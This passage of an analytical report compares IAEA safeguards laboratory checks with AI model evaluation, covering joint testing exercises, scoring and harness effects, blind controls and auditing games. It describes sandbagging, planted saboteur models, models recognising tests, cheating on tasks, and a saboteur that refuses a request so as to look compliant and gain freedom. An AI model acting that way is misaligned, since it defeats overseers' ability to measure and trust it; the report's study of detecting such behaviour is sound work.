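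Keeping the second laboratory's identity secret would make cheating much harder. If the agency chose two of its 26 outside laboratories at random for each sample, a government that controlled one laboratory would receive one sample in 13. To falsify a result safely, it would also have to corrupt the second laboratory, without knowing which of the other 25 it was. A government that controlled two laboratories would have both of them analyse the same sample only once in 325 samples. The real odds are less favourable to the agency, because not every laboratory can do every kind of analysis.

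### International Target Values

Two honest laboratories rarely get identical results, so the IAEA needs to know how large a difference is normal. The latest version of its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the expected errors for measurements of declared nuclear material.

A target value is the uncertainty that a typical laboratory at a nuclear facility should be able to achieve under normal conditions. The best laboratories can do better. The values are goals and reference points, and laboratories are not required to meet them. For an electronic balance that weighs up to 20 kg, for example, the target is 0.02 per cent each for random and systematic error, or about 0.03 per cent when combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the volume of a dilute solution in a process tank, which is much harder to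 measure, the combined target is 1.4 per cent.

European safeguards researchers drew up the first such list in 1979, and the IAEA issued its own in 1993. The agency now has more than 30 years of operators' declared values paired with its inspectors' measurements of the same material. Its statisticians use the differences between the two to estimate random and systematic errors. Experts from nuclear plants, laboratories and inspectorates then review the estimates.

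This method can catch errors that nobody has thought of. When chemists calculate their own uncertainty, they add up the sources of error they know about, so the total is too small if they have missed one. Comparing the operator's and inspector's results also captures the effect of a missed source, but only if it affects the two sets of results differently.

China, Russia and the United States all named contacts for the latest revision, so before they had a particular result to argue about, they had helped decide how large an honest error can be. AI evaluators would need many more paired results than they have now to draw up a similar list.

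### When two measurements disagree

To compare two results, an analyst can divide the difference between them by their combined standard uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. The formula assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent.

Suppose one laboratory finds 4.402 per cent uranium-235 in a powder and another finds 4.415 per cent, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.004. The difference of 0.013 is 2.3 times the combined uncertainty of 0.0057 (z = 2.3). Analysts commonly review differences of more than twice the combined uncertainty, so this pair would need review.

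If the errors are normally distributed, a difference at least this large happens by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so it would not show that either laboratory had made a mistake. In 600 such comparisons, about 13 pairs would differ this much even if no laboratory made a mistake. The reviewers might look for a copying error or a badly calibrated instrument, and then have someone measure the remaining powder.

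The difference is also small in practical terms. In a drum with 88 kg of uranium, 0.013 percentage points is about 11 grams of uranium-235. But if one laboratory's result is always higher by that amount, the two will disagree by about 11 kg over a thousand drums.

The comparison depends on both laboratories reporting their uncertainty honestly. A laboratory that exaggerates its uncertainty can appear to agree with almost any other. If each had claimed an uncertainty of 0.02 instead of 0.004, z would be only 0.5 and nobody would review the results. Target values discourage exaggeration because reviewers can ask why a laboratory's uncertainty is five times what others achieve.

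### When two evaluations disagree

The same calculation works for AI evaluations. Suppose two laboratories test the same model, each on its own random sample of 200 questions from a large pool, and the model scores 60 per cent in one and 68 per cent in the other. The standard errors of the two scores are about 3.5 and 3.3 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, and the 8-point gap is 1.7 times that. A gap at least this large would happen by chance about one time in ten, so it is not good evidence that the laboratories did anything differently.

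If each score came from 1,000 questions, the same two scores would be 3.7 standard errors apart. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 5,000 comparisons, so the laboratories should look for another cause.

This formula is wrong if both laboratories use the same questions. It allows for the possibility that one laboratory drew easier questions, which cannot happen with a shared set, so it overstates how much the scores should differ by chance. The laboratories should instead compare the results question by question.

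Suppose the two laboratories share 200 questions and again get 60 and 68 per cent. The model answers 116 questions correctly in both laboratories and 60 incorrectly in both. These 176 questions don't show which laboratory gets higher scores. Of the other 24, the model answers 20 correctly only in the second laboratory and 4 correctly only in the first. If the laboratories were equivalent, each of the 24 would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would happen about once in 650 times. The paired comparison gives strong evidence of a difference that the first formula would have missed.

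If the 200 shared questions happen to be easier than the rest of the pool, both laboratories' scores will be too high and comparing them will not reveal it. Sharing also requires the laboratories to show each other their questions, which rival governments may refuse to allow if the questions concern weapons. With separate sets, each side can keep its questions secret, but detecting the same difference in scores takes far more questions.

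The model's randomness adds to the problem. If a model solves a task half the time and two laboratories each let it try once, they will get different results half the time. Repeated attempts reduce this error but do not correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### The joint testing exercises

AI evaluators have come closest to duplicate analysis in a series of joint tests by government institutes. The institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British member, UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

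In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that an international AI agency could grow out of this network. But China is not a member, so the exercises show how well friendly governments can compare results, which is much easier than comparing them between rivals.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network has published three joint exercises. The institutes mainly wanted to learn about testing methods, so the scores are better evidence about evaluation than about the models.

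In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on two public tests. GSM8K contains primary-school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that cannot be answered from the text, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

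| Institute | GSM8K, per cent correct | SQuAD 2.0, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, the results at first differed by as much as 6.5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they allowed the model to write. A model that reaches the length limit before giving its final answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct.

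Sharing code was a good way to find the mistake, but it made the institutes' later agreement weaker evidence that their scores were right. If laboratories look for errors only until their results match, they will stop too early when they all have the same error. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. If the margins are standard errors, the difference is about twice the combined standard error. But because both institutes used the same test, only a paired comparison could show whether the difference is real.

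The larger gap on SQuAD 2.0 had a different cause. The British and Singaporean institutes gave the model basic instructions, while the American institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions for this test. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, or about 19 combined standard errors on the same assumption about the margins, which is too large a gap to be chance. The institutes tested the same weights but measured how well the model did with different amounts of help.

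The network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. The 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

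Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated them in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin Chinese, with the same settings but slightly different systems for running the models. These repeats were the closest thing in the exercise to sending a matching sample to a second laboratory. For the other languages, members mainly translated the prompts and graded answers that Singapore had collected. This gave a second check on the grades but not on how Singapore had run the models.

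The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. The European Commission announced the results in July 2025 in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

In one half of the exercise, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were explicit requests for help with fraud. Others were harmless requests, but involved a file containing a hidden malicious instruction or a risk that a careless agent would reveal private information. Human graders judged that the better model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent.

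Two further models graded the same transcripts, so the exercise also measured how much graders differ. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The averages were about 23 and 28 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judge models were more lenient than the humans in most languages. But the human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

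The other half of the exercise was on cybersecurity. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia each tested two models with public weights, which they called Model E and Model F. The tasks were hacking puzzles from two public sets, with 40 professional-level tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All three institutes began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then each changed different settings to see the effects. The exercise therefore provides more evidence about the settings than about whether three laboratories get the same answer.

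The choice of puzzles affected the scores most. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. "Temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, affected only Model E. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the model's average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent. UK AISI's shorter account lists Model F as the sensitive one, presumably because somebody swapped the labels. Such a slip is easy to make and hard for readers to notice when models have codes instead of names.

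Repeated attempts were important because, on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The uncertainty in its score fell over the first five attempts and changed little over the next five.

Ten members may provide fewer than ten independent measurements. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks about fraud and analysed results for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. A government that doesn't run the model itself can question the choice of tasks, but it has to trust somebody else's account of what the model did.

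In 2026 the network published its first guidance on best practice, which covers how evaluators can make their settings and scoring comparable. This is a first step towards an equivalent of the target values used by nuclear laboratories, though agreeing on how far two results may differ is harder than agreeing on a method.

### Harness and scoring

The differences can be much larger with newer models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two results for the model. It scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

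Both scores are correct, and asking more questions would not close the gap between them. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. A government worried about what the model can do should pay more attention to the higher score, because anyone with access to the same features could get a similar result. But in a dispute between rivals, the developer's government would have strong reason to prefer the lower score.

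Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

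The range is so wide because the time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50 per cent. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly 40 per cent of the time and cheats to get a correct-looking result another 20 per cent. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40 per cent and a time horizon shorter than these tasks, while counting it as success gives a rate of 60 per cent and a longer horizon. When the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the two estimates can be very far apart.

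Two laboratories could therefore see the same behavior from the same model and report time horizons that differ by a factor of 24. If they keep their transcripts, they can resolve this disagreement more easily than one about the harness, because they can apply each other's rules to the same attempts. A disagreement about the harness requires running the test again, because transcripts from a weak harness don't show what the model would have done in a better one.

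### What agreement proves

If two laboratories agree, their result is unlikely to come from a slip or a dishonest analyst in only one of them. Their agreement is much weaker evidence against errors they share. For example, if both use a spike from the same mislabelled batch, they will get the same wrong result.

The third joint exercise contained errors of this kind. One Intercode task told the model to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This caused four of ten attempts to fail, and any laboratory that used the task could have recorded similar failures. In another task, the model had to download a file, but the test machine could not find the website. Both models failed all ten attempts, although Seah and colleagues could open the file in an ordinary browser. A second laboratory with the same setup would have seemed to confirm that neither model could do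 the task.

Graders can share errors too. One task required an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Human graders recognised it as malicious, but the judge models classed it as harmless. Anyone who relied on the judges' agreement would have been more confident in the wrong answer.

Shared errors limit how much a second laboratory can help. Suppose two laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25 per cent. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that both use the same faulty test, and the rest of each laboratory's 5 per cent comes from independent mistakes, the chance that both miss it is about 2.1 per cent. A third laboratory using the same test would lower this only to about 2.0 per cent, and adding more laboratories could not bring it below 2 per cent.

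Two low scores are weaker evidence of inability than they seem, because both laboratories may have used a poor harness. A single high score can be more informative. If a model completes a dangerous task in one laboratory without cheating or having seen the answer, it can do the task, whatever the other laboratory finds. Swipe samples have the same asymmetry, because a highly enriched uranium particle on one cloth still needs an explanation even if a second cloth is clean.

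Laboratories can reduce shared errors by using different methods, as chemists do. AI evaluators could write their own tasks, build their own harnesses and use different graders, but a gap between their scores would then be harder to interpret.

An inspectorate could get around this by testing in two rounds. This proposal is an inference from the nuclear procedure and the joint exercises. In the first round, both laboratories would run the same tasks in the same harness, using questions they are willing to share with each other. A paired comparison should find no significant difference, and if it did, one laboratory would probably have the wrong model file or a software fault. In the second round, each laboratory would use its own secret tasks and try to get the model's best performance. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to examine the higher-scoring laboratory's methods,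 and averaging the scores would hide that gap.

Even this would fail if the model recognised both tests and deliberately underperformed in them. To catch an error that every laboratory shares, the inspectorate needs some cases whose right answer it already knows.

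## Blind control samples and models that recognise a test

A sample whose uranium content the IAEA already knows can expose an error that two laboratories share, such as one caused by a mislabelled spike. The agency mixes these samples with the real swipes it sends to outside laboratories. According to Dixit, it uses them to check the laboratories' measurements against its own standards.

A laboratory that recognised a control sample could give it to its best analyst, clean the instrument beforehand and repeat any odd measurement. The result would show the laboratory's best work rather than the routine work the agency wants to assess.

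The contents of a control sample determine which failures it can catch. A cloth with one highly enriched uranium particle among thousands of natural ones tests whether analysts find that particle. A cloth with only natural uranium tests whether the laboratory is clean, because any enriched particle the analysts report must have come from somewhere else. A laboratory that hides enriched particles to protect an ally would pass every control of natural uranium, so the agency has to plant particles like the ones the laboratory would want to hide.

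The controls also need to look like real samples. An experienced analyst would probably be suspicious of a cloth that held only clean, identical grains of uranium oxide, so a convincing control needs some ordinary dirt.

### Making particles of known composition

For bulk analysis, a chemist can dissolve uranium of known composition and dilute it to the level found on a swipe. Particle analysis requires grains about a micrometre across with a known isotopic composition, which are much harder to make. *Aspects of Crystal Growth and Atomic-Scale Characterization of Uranium Oxide MicroParticles* reports that laboratories can get certified reference materials for bulk analysis but have a limited choice for particles.

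In 2023, Savannah River, an American government laboratory in South Carolina, qualified to make such particles for the agency. It worked with two other American laboratories, Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest, and the research and development took more than six years (Savannah River National Laboratory, 2023). Laboratories use the particles to develop new methods, check their results and trace measurements back to a known standard.

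Tenner, Naes and colleagues (2023) explain in *New Particle Working Standards for NWAL Particle Laboratory Calibration and Quality Control* that the IAEA sets isotopic requirements for the particles, and that Los Alamos measures batches from Savannah River and Pacific Northwest. The agency therefore does not rely only on the manufacturer to say what the particles contain. However, all three laboratories belong to the same government, and a laboratory that has handled a batch might recognise it later in a control. The agency would have to track which laboratories have handled which particles.

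The supply is still a problem. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside help. One is quality control of the laboratory network, including certified reference materials, particularly for particle analysis.

Laboratories also have to qualify before they receive real samples. This usually takes two to five years, according to Balsley and colleagues, and a laboratory qualifies only for particular kinds of work. Savannah River qualified for measuring plutonium by mass spectrometry in 2016. It added uranium titration and isotope dilution in 2022, and reference particles in 2023.

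### A comparison round with undisclosed values

A laboratory can also take part in a comparison round, in which many laboratories measure the same material without knowing its composition. Unlike with a blind control, the laboratories know they are being tested. *NUSIMEP-8* (Jakopič, Buják and colleagues, 2014) describes a round that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised for laboratories that do bulk analysis, including those in the IAEA network.

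The organisers dissolved nuclear fuel containing uranium and plutonium, added natural uranium and diluted the solution until each gram held about 10 billionths of a gram of uranium and 0.1 billionths of a gram of plutonium. They filled 70 small bottles and sent one to each participant between June 2012 and May 2013. Twenty-five laboratories registered and 19 reported results, including ten laboratories from the IAEA network. The organisers revealed the correct values in October 2013 and promised not to disclose which result came from which laboratory.

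They scored each result with the formula

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is an allowance based on the IAEA's accuracy goals. The organisers classed scores between −2 and 2 as satisfactory, those beyond −3 or 3 as unsatisfactory, and the rest as questionable. The reference ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 was 0.0068092, and σ was 0.5 per cent of that. A laboratory that reported 0.00690 would get a z of 2.7, a questionable score.

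This score does not account for the uncertainty a laboratory claims for its own result. The organisers therefore also checked whether each result agreed with the reference value within the stated uncertainties, and whether the claimed uncertainty met the IAEA's goal, so that no laboratory could pass by exaggerating its uncertainty.

| Isotope ratio | Largest error with a satisfactory z | Laboratories scored | Satisfactory z | Passed all three checks |
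|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 to uranium-238 | 1% | 17 | 41% | 24% |
| Uranium-234 to uranium-238 | 10% | 16 | 75% | 50% |
| Uranium-236 to uranium-238 | 10% | 11 | 18% | 9% |
| Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | 10% | 15 | 100% | 87% |

Fewer than half of the 17 laboratories got a satisfactory score on the ratio that shows enrichment, and nine were more than 1.5 per cent off. Accuracy seems to matter most for this ratio, and the laboratories had to be ten times as accurate on it as on the others. An error of 1.5 per cent would not make natural uranium look like bomb material, but it could hide the difference between 0.72 and 0.73 per cent uranium-235, which a few highly enriched particles in a lot of natural dust might produce. The figures include laboratories outside the IAEA network, one of them from the clinical field, so they are not a pass rate for the network.

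The low scores for uranium-236 are weak evidence about the laboratories' performance, because the reference value itself was uncertain by about half, which Jakopič and colleagues acknowledge was too much for the purpose. The organisers also made an analytical error while separating the uranium, so they could not check directly that it was the same in every bottle. They had good reasons to think it was, since they had diluted it from a solution that a second laboratory had verified. But they also cited expert participants' success in reproducing the reference values, which is slightly circular because those values are the basis for grading the participants.

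The organisers asked the laboratories to use their routine procedures, and 15 of the 19 said they had. The other four may not have had a routine for this kind of solution. Even so, a laboratory that knows its result will be graded has good reason to take more care than usual, and a blind control prevents that.

### How many controls are enough

Suppose a laboratory gets a share p of its samples wrong, at random. It gets one control right with probability 1 − p, and k controls all right with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one control exposes it is therefore

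1 − (1 − p)^k

If the laboratory gets a fifth of its samples wrong (p = 0.2), ten controls have an 89 per cent chance of detecting the problem, while three have only a 49 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent takes 14 controls. If the laboratory gets one sample in 20 wrong, ten controls have a 40 per cent chance of detecting the problem, and reaching 95 per cent takes 59.

A good laboratory that makes a mistake on 2 per cent of samples has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one of ten controls wrong, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that a laboratory is bad. The agency should treat a failed control as a reason to look for the cause, and probably to send more controls.

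The formula also assumes that the laboratory treats controls like any other sample. If the bad laboratory recognises half of them and takes special care with those, the chance of exposing it with ten controls falls from 89 to 65 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many the agency sends.

Nuclear laboratories handle enough samples for blind controls to work, though not quickly. If the IAEA had divided its 1,240 subsamples in 2024 equally among Seibersdorf and 26 outside laboratories, each would have received about 46. One control for every ten real samples would give each laboratory four or five controls a year, or ten in a little over two years.

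AI evaluators would have far fewer opportunities for blind controls than safeguards laboratories, because only a handful of companies make frontier models and each releases only a few a year. An evaluator that tests six real models a year, with one control for every two of them, would see three controls a year. Three controls would have about an even chance of exposing an evaluator that gets a fifth of its cases wrong. Ten controls would take more than three years, and by then the evaluator would probably be using different tests on very different models.

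An inspectorate could use more controls than real models, but it would have to pay for the extra evaluations, and the evaluators would know that any given model was probably a control. It could instead have evaluators examine many planted models in a short period before they start on real ones, which would be closer to the IAEA's qualification process than to its blind controls.

### Models with a planted property

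For AI, a control could be a model trained to have a particular property, which evaluators then have to find. Researchers call such exercises auditing games and have used them to compare methods. The idea of using them to check an international laboratory is an inference from nuclear practice.

The most relevant study for rival states concerns sandbagging, the researchers' term for a model doing worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and some of the other three had harmless habits that could look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming, without being told how many there were. They first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different instructions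 and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

Anthropic tested its own procedure for checking models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of the three saboteurs and two honest models, and one researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

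In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, with four differently trained models for each behaviour. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses in each run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

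| Planted property | Evaluator | Planted cases found | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperformance, no training allowed | One team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Underperformance, training allowed | The same team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage | One researcher with an automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Hidden behaviours, ordinary chat only | Automated agent | 35.5% of runs | No honest models included |
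| Hidden behaviours, best extra tool | Automated agent | 58.0% of runs | No honest models included |

In the first round, the institute's team classified only one of the five models correctly, and the one model it was confident about deploying was an underperformer. After training the models, it identified that underperformer and correctly judged another model to be honest, but became less sure about the underperformer it had identified in the first round. Tossing a coin for each model would give no more than one correct answer out of five 19 per cent of the time, so the exercise is too small to show that the team did worse than chance, but it gives no reason to think that the team did much better.

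The false alarms would be a serious problem between rival states. Suppose one submitted model in ten deliberately underperforms, and evaluators match the team's second-round results, catching half of the underperformers and flagging two-thirds of the honest models. Only about one flagged model in 13 would be an underperformer. Five models are too few to establish such rates, but a government could easily cite these results to dismiss an accusation.

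Anthropic's researcher got all five right, which guessing would achieve only one time in 32. The automated agent did much worse alone, because its summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid that evidence, just as bulk analysis of a swipe can miss a highly enriched particle. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most suspicious scores, much as an analyst using SIMS picks out unusual particles and measures them one by one.

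In *AuditBench*, results depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Models that had learned more thoroughly not to admit to their behaviour were harder to investigate. Some tools also made the agent less successful by giving it false leads. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models falsely reported having problems.

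Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. A single success rate for "AI auditing" would mean very little, because these exercises differed so much in what the evaluators had to find, how well the models hid it and what tools the evaluators could use.

### Whether planted cases predict real ones

A laboratory that finds a manufactured particle of 60 per cent enriched uranium should also find a similar one from a real enrichment plant. Real particles may be dirtier or less regular, but the uranium-235 atoms in both are identical. A behaviour planted in an AI model, however, may be easier or harder to find than one that arose naturally.

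Planted behaviours could be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes only a small part of its internal workings, so tools that inspect those workings may detect the change more easily than a tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training. An evaluator could then score very well on planted models by detecting signs of recent tampering, but miss every real case.

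Control models could also be too hard to detect. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a model that decides for itself to underperform would probably have to reason about when and how to do it. Evaluators who can read that reasoning might find such a model easier to catch than the models in the exercise, which had learned to underperform directly and did not need to think about it.

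For an inspectorate, though, a model deliberately trained to fail is a realistic case, because a rival government might submit one. Taylor and colleagues say their exercise represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. The uncertainty about natural cases therefore matters less to an inspectorate than to a company that wants to know whether its own model has developed a hidden tendency. But a hostile state would have much more time and money than the institute's team, and it would not have to follow the rules that limited the team.

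The evaluators also worked under restrictions that an inspectorate might not impose. They could not compare the five models with each other or try to identify the original models from which the others came, and the opposing team chose the tests. An inspectorate would presumably choose its own tests, but it might lack the underlying model for comparison, because a rival would not provide one.

Failures on planted cases are easier to interpret than successes. If an evaluator can't find a planted underperforming model, its verdict on a real one deserves little trust. A success shows that the method works on one kind of case. It is stronger evidence about real models if the planted ones differ widely and their makers did not know how the evaluators would look for them.

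It would also be hard to keep the test blind. *AuditBench* used Meta's Llama 3.3 for its main results, and evaluators would soon notice that a control built on Llama 3.3 was not a rival's newest frontier model. A convincing control would have to be made from the frontier model itself, as Anthropic's saboteurs were. The developer would probably have to make the control or let the inspectorate train a copy of the model inside an enclave. A control made by the developer could test the evaluators but not the developer, who would know the answer.

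### What accreditation would add

Governments and companies often rely on accreditation to judge whether a laboratory is competent. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers areas such as staff training, records, impartiality, validating methods and calculating uncertainty. A separate body inspects the laboratory and accredits it for particular procedures. According to the IAEA's *Laboratory proficiency testing*, a laboratory must also take part in independent tests of its performance. More than 500 laboratories a year take part in the agency's own tests for environmental measurements, which are separate from the safeguards network.

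Applying such a standard to AI evaluators could prevent some of the mistakes made in the joint exercises. Evaluators that had to check every task before using it would be more likely to notice a misnamed file, and having to keep careful records would make them less likely to swap the labels of two models. They would also have to state an uncertainty and explain how they calculated it, which would make it harder to leave out the effect of a poor harness.

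Accreditation does not guarantee a correct result. All 19 laboratories that reported in the NUSIMEP-8 comparison round were certified, accredited or authorised for that type of analysis, and all but one worked under a formal quality system. Yet fewer than half of the laboratories that were scored on the main uranium ratio measured it accurately enough. The round exposed errors that inspections of their paperwork had presumably missed.

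AI evaluators also have no agreed procedures to be accredited for. An inspector could confirm that an evaluator had followed its written method for detecting deliberate underperformance, but the methods themselves were unreliable in the institute's exercise. An accreditor would need a regular supply of planted models with undisclosed properties. *AuditBench* offers a starting point, but it publishes its models and their behaviours so that other researchers can use them. Evaluators could practise on them until they passed, so a formal test would need new models each time.

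### Models that recognise a test

Blind controls test the laboratory because chemists, unlike the uranium they analyse, can change their behaviour in response to a test. An AI model being tested can do the same. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

States also respond to inspections, as Iran did when it renovated the building at Parchin. But Iran had to do the work beforehand and could not be certain that it had removed everything, whereas a model can treat each question differently as it receives it.

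A chemist who recognises a control sample will probably work more carefully. For a model, the effect of recognising a test depends on what the evaluators are measuring. In a test of behaviour, the model might behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, it would look safer if it did worse. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that it always raises scores or always lowers them.

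In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models how likely each was to be a test. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher probability 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the people in the study and 50 per cent for guessing. Both people and models recognised tests more easily when an agent was carrying out a task than in an ordinary chat.

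These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considers the possibility unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. This probably underestimates recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The rate also depends on how artificial the scenarios are, so an evaluator using more realistic ones might get a much lower figure for the same model.

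Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals that they associated with recognising a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI models took fewer forbidden covert actions when their reasoning included the idea that they were being tested. All these models are at least about a year old, and it would be rash to assume that newer ones are worse at recognising tests.

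In a simulated scenario, an employee told one of Anthropic's saboteur models to release another model without permission. The saboteur considered whether the request was real or a test, then refused, reasoning that this would look compliant and might earn it more freedom later. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have given it a good mark, but the researcher could also read its reasoning, where it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any of the saboteurs to recognise tests and behave well in them, and they list this as future work.

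Evaluators can best make their scenarios more realistic by basing them on records of how people use the model. Anthropic has such records for Claude. A rival state's inspectorate would have to ask the developer for them, and the developer could refuse on privacy grounds or supply only carefully chosen ones.

### Getting a model to show its full ability

A model can also score too low without recognising that it is being tested. It may need clearer instructions, more time or better tools, and supplying these is called elicitation. Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points, which can be explained without supposing that the model was holding back in the standard harness.

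Deliberate underperformance is difficult to prove because a model that improves with evaluators' help may have been underperforming on purpose or may have learned something new. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, further training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, which is partly why the evaluators could not rely on an improvement to identify underperforming models.

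An inspectorate that only wants to know what a model can do may not need to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability. It could train a copy of the model on a few worked examples, test that copy and report its score, without accusing anyone. The AI Security Institute still considers detection important, because a model that underperforms deliberately may be deceptive in other ways. Detection would also matter to rival governments, because proof that a developer had trained its model to fail would be evidence of cheating.

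The method has practical limits. The evaluators need permission to train the model, which outside testers often do not get. They also need correct examples, which are hard to write for long, open-ended tasks with no single right answer. If the test concerns a weapon, the inspectorate may not want to write down a correct example. The trained copy also has a different hash from the model the developer submitted, so the inspectorate would have to record how it made the copy and destroy it afterwards.

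The opposite claim, that a developer has removed a dangerous ability from its model, is even harder to check, because a model can fail every relevant test and still have the ability. Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to tell whether a model had lost an ability or was just not using it, so they had to limit how much worse the honest models in their exercise could become. A large drop might have concealed an underperformer. A treaty that required states to remove certain abilities from their models would face the same difficulty but could not set such a limit.

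### Finding an ability and failing to find one

A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose an inspectorate thinks a model is equally likely to have a certain ability or not. If the model has it, the test reveals this 60 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, it still appears to succeed 1 per cent of the time, because of a leaked answer or a scoring error. A success raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50 to 98 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to 29 per cent.

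The same numbers could apply to a swipe. A cloth might have a 60 per cent chance of yielding a particle if it came from a building where people handled highly enriched uranium, and a 1 per cent chance of being contaminated if it came from a building where nobody did. But inspectors can take more cloths, so an absence of particles can eventually become good evidence. If five cloths from different rooms all come back clean, and each had an independent 60 per cent chance of revealing the uranium, the probability that it was there falls to about 1 per cent.

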